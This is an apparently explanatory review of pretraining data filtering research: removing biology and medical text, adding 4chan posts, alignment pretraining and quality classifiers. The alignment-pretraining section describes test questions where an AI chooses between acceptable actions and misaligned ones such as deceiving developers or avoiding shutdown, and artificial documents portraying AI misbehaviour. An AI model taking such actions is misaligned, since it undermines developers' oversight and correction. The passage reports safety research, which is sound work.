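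The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but fairly harmless knowledge, to measure what the models had lost. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology and on tests of common sense and reading.

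The effect also persisted through further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the filtered models remained substantially resistant. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One failed even when the new training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not undo the effect of filtering. But the filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them.

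Later work makes the durability less certain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of FineWeb-Edu and trained models of up to one billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about 0.0005% of its pretraining text, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The 300 million tokens in the biology experiment were about 0.05% of the pretraining text. But the measures differ, because a model can probably predict medical papers better as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, while it needs specific facts to answer questions about them. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the 6.9-billion-parameter models and disputed that their resistance comes only from the missing information.

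Filtering may affect larger models more. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained with and without medical text. Removing whole documents made the largest model about as good at predicting medical papers as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens made it about as good as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute. Both effects were weaker in smaller models.

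### Adding toxic text

Removing text had the intended effect in the biology experiment, but in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a case where adding unwanted text helped. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a fairly clean corpus, plus posts from the forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed, varied the 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the total, and trained two models per setting. They chose the posts for their tone and did not check their accuracy.

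They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They used a prompt asking for respectful answers, and steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from toxicity while it writes. They also fine-tuned models on example answers, or trained them to prefer the better of two answers (DPO). A separate program rated the responses from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic. The table gives results for two sets of test prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

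| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen: clean text only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean text only | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

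The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic than it after every treatment. The benefit of steering was greatest at about 10% 4chan posts and declined at higher proportions.

The results for strong steering look better than they are, because it also damages general ability. It raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model and from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. With weak steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.65 and a ToxiGen score of 16.3, both better than the strongly steered clean model's. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model's advantage disappeared with stronger steering. DPO gives cleaner evidence because it left the two models with almost equal losses, 2.73 and 2.71.

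### Why toxic text can help

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal list of numbers. It has more concepts than numbers in the list, so some directions must overlap. If **v**ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *i* = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

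Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Moving the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from informal speech, which damages harmless writing. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves only 3 units away from informal speech.

To test whether more examples reduce entanglement, the researchers trained tiny models on artificial sequences with 12 patterns but only four internal dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare, its entanglement was high, and it fell sharply as they added examples. They could not measure entanglement the same way in larger models, so they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the models' activations. The classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate for a model trained with 25% 4chan posts than for the clean model. They were also very accurate for more of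 the 4chan-trained model's components, and steering acts on those components. This fits the explanation but does not prove that lower entanglement caused the better results.

### How the corpus portrays AI

Text about AI can affect how a model behaves when a prompt identifies it as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text after removing documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the main corpus. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents about AI systems in risky situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

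The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one acceptable and one misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. They based 2,671 of the questions on articles and wrote artificial documents about the same situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after identical post-training on example conversations and preferred answers.

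| Pretraining text | Articles, before | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and most of it remained after post-training. The effect also carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorised the right choices. Fictional stories about kind AI systems were much less effective. The artificial documents describe invented events, so the row without AI text is the closest test of accurate text. That result is still ambiguous because the filter removed both fiction and research.

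After post-training, the model trained on bad behaviour behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples may make bad behaviour easier to correct later, as in the 4chan experiment. But when they added the same kind of documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action on 67% of the article questions before post-training and 45% after it.

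These effects were measured on one model per setting, using choices between two written options. Such choices may not predict what a model does when it can act. Adding documents that show good behaviour lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when they were added. Tice and colleagues could not tell how much of that drop was ordinary variation between runs.

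### What a quality classifier measures

Developers make a broader choice about acceptable text when they filter for "quality". They usually train a classifier to tell a small reference set, such as Wikipedia or books, from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages it scores highest. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* cautions that a reference set is unlikely to include every kind of good text.

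Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, showed that the pages with the highest scores are not simply those most like the reference set. An ideal classifier gives page *x* the score

score(*x*) = *p*(*x* in the reference set) / [*p*(*x* in the reference set) + *p*(*x* on the web)]

Suppose encyclopedia entries make up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web, while worked science problems make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The classifier scores the entries 0.67 and the problems 0.91, although the reference set contains twice as many entries. It favours text that is common in the reference set and rare on the web.

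Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with different reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a school science test. But with two of the reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The gains therefore came more from removing typical web text than from imitating the reference set.

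A page's quality score depends on the developers' choice of reference set and on the rest of the web. The same virology chapter could score high against medical textbooks and low against a collection of mathematics.

### Whether these are data errors

The virology chapter contains no errors if an error is defined as a mismatch with the real world. A rude forum post is likewise a correct record of what its author wrote. Either can still be a fault under "fitness for use". The chapter, for example, may be unsuitable for a public chatbot but essential for a model that helps vaccine researchers.

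The 4chan experiment complicates even this standard, because the same posts made the untreated model worse and the treated model better. Whether the posts were suitable depended on what the developers did after pretraining, as well as on how many were included. A clerk can correct a wrong phone number in the publisher's staff list, but an accurate virology chapter has no error to correct. Developers can only keep it, remove it or add something beside it, so "unsuitable" describes such text better than "erroneous".

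### Gaps left by filtering

Filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects, according to Longpre and colleagues (cited by Li and colleagues). Filtering also made Maini and colleagues' model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Tice and colleagues' model trained without text about AI scored higher than the ordinary model on a test of traits such as manipulativeness, perhaps because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

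O'Brien and colleagues reply that knowledge and tendencies differ. Detailed scientific facts come from a small number of documents, and a model cannot easily work them out if those documents are missing. A tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, and a model may need examples of it to learn what to avoid. This difference would reconcile their result with the 4chan experiment, but they present it as a hypothesis, and no experiment described here varied both kinds of text in the same models.

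A model may also be able to refuse questions about a subject it never learned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model pretrained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. But the model pretrained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model may have learned only to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so this approach would not suit a developer who wanted different rules for each.

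Adding good examples to the training data may improve a model's behaviour without leaving a gap in its knowledge. Many of Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model learns about the danger as well as the preferred response. Adding examples does not help when the aim is to keep facts out of a model.

Filtering out facts also affects neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's one-billion-parameter model, removing medical text raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27, to biology questions by 0.44 and to questions in other subjects by 0.03. More precise filtering can reduce this damage. In models of 521 million parameters, removing medical tokens instead of whole documents did less harm to performance in biology for the same drop in medical ability.
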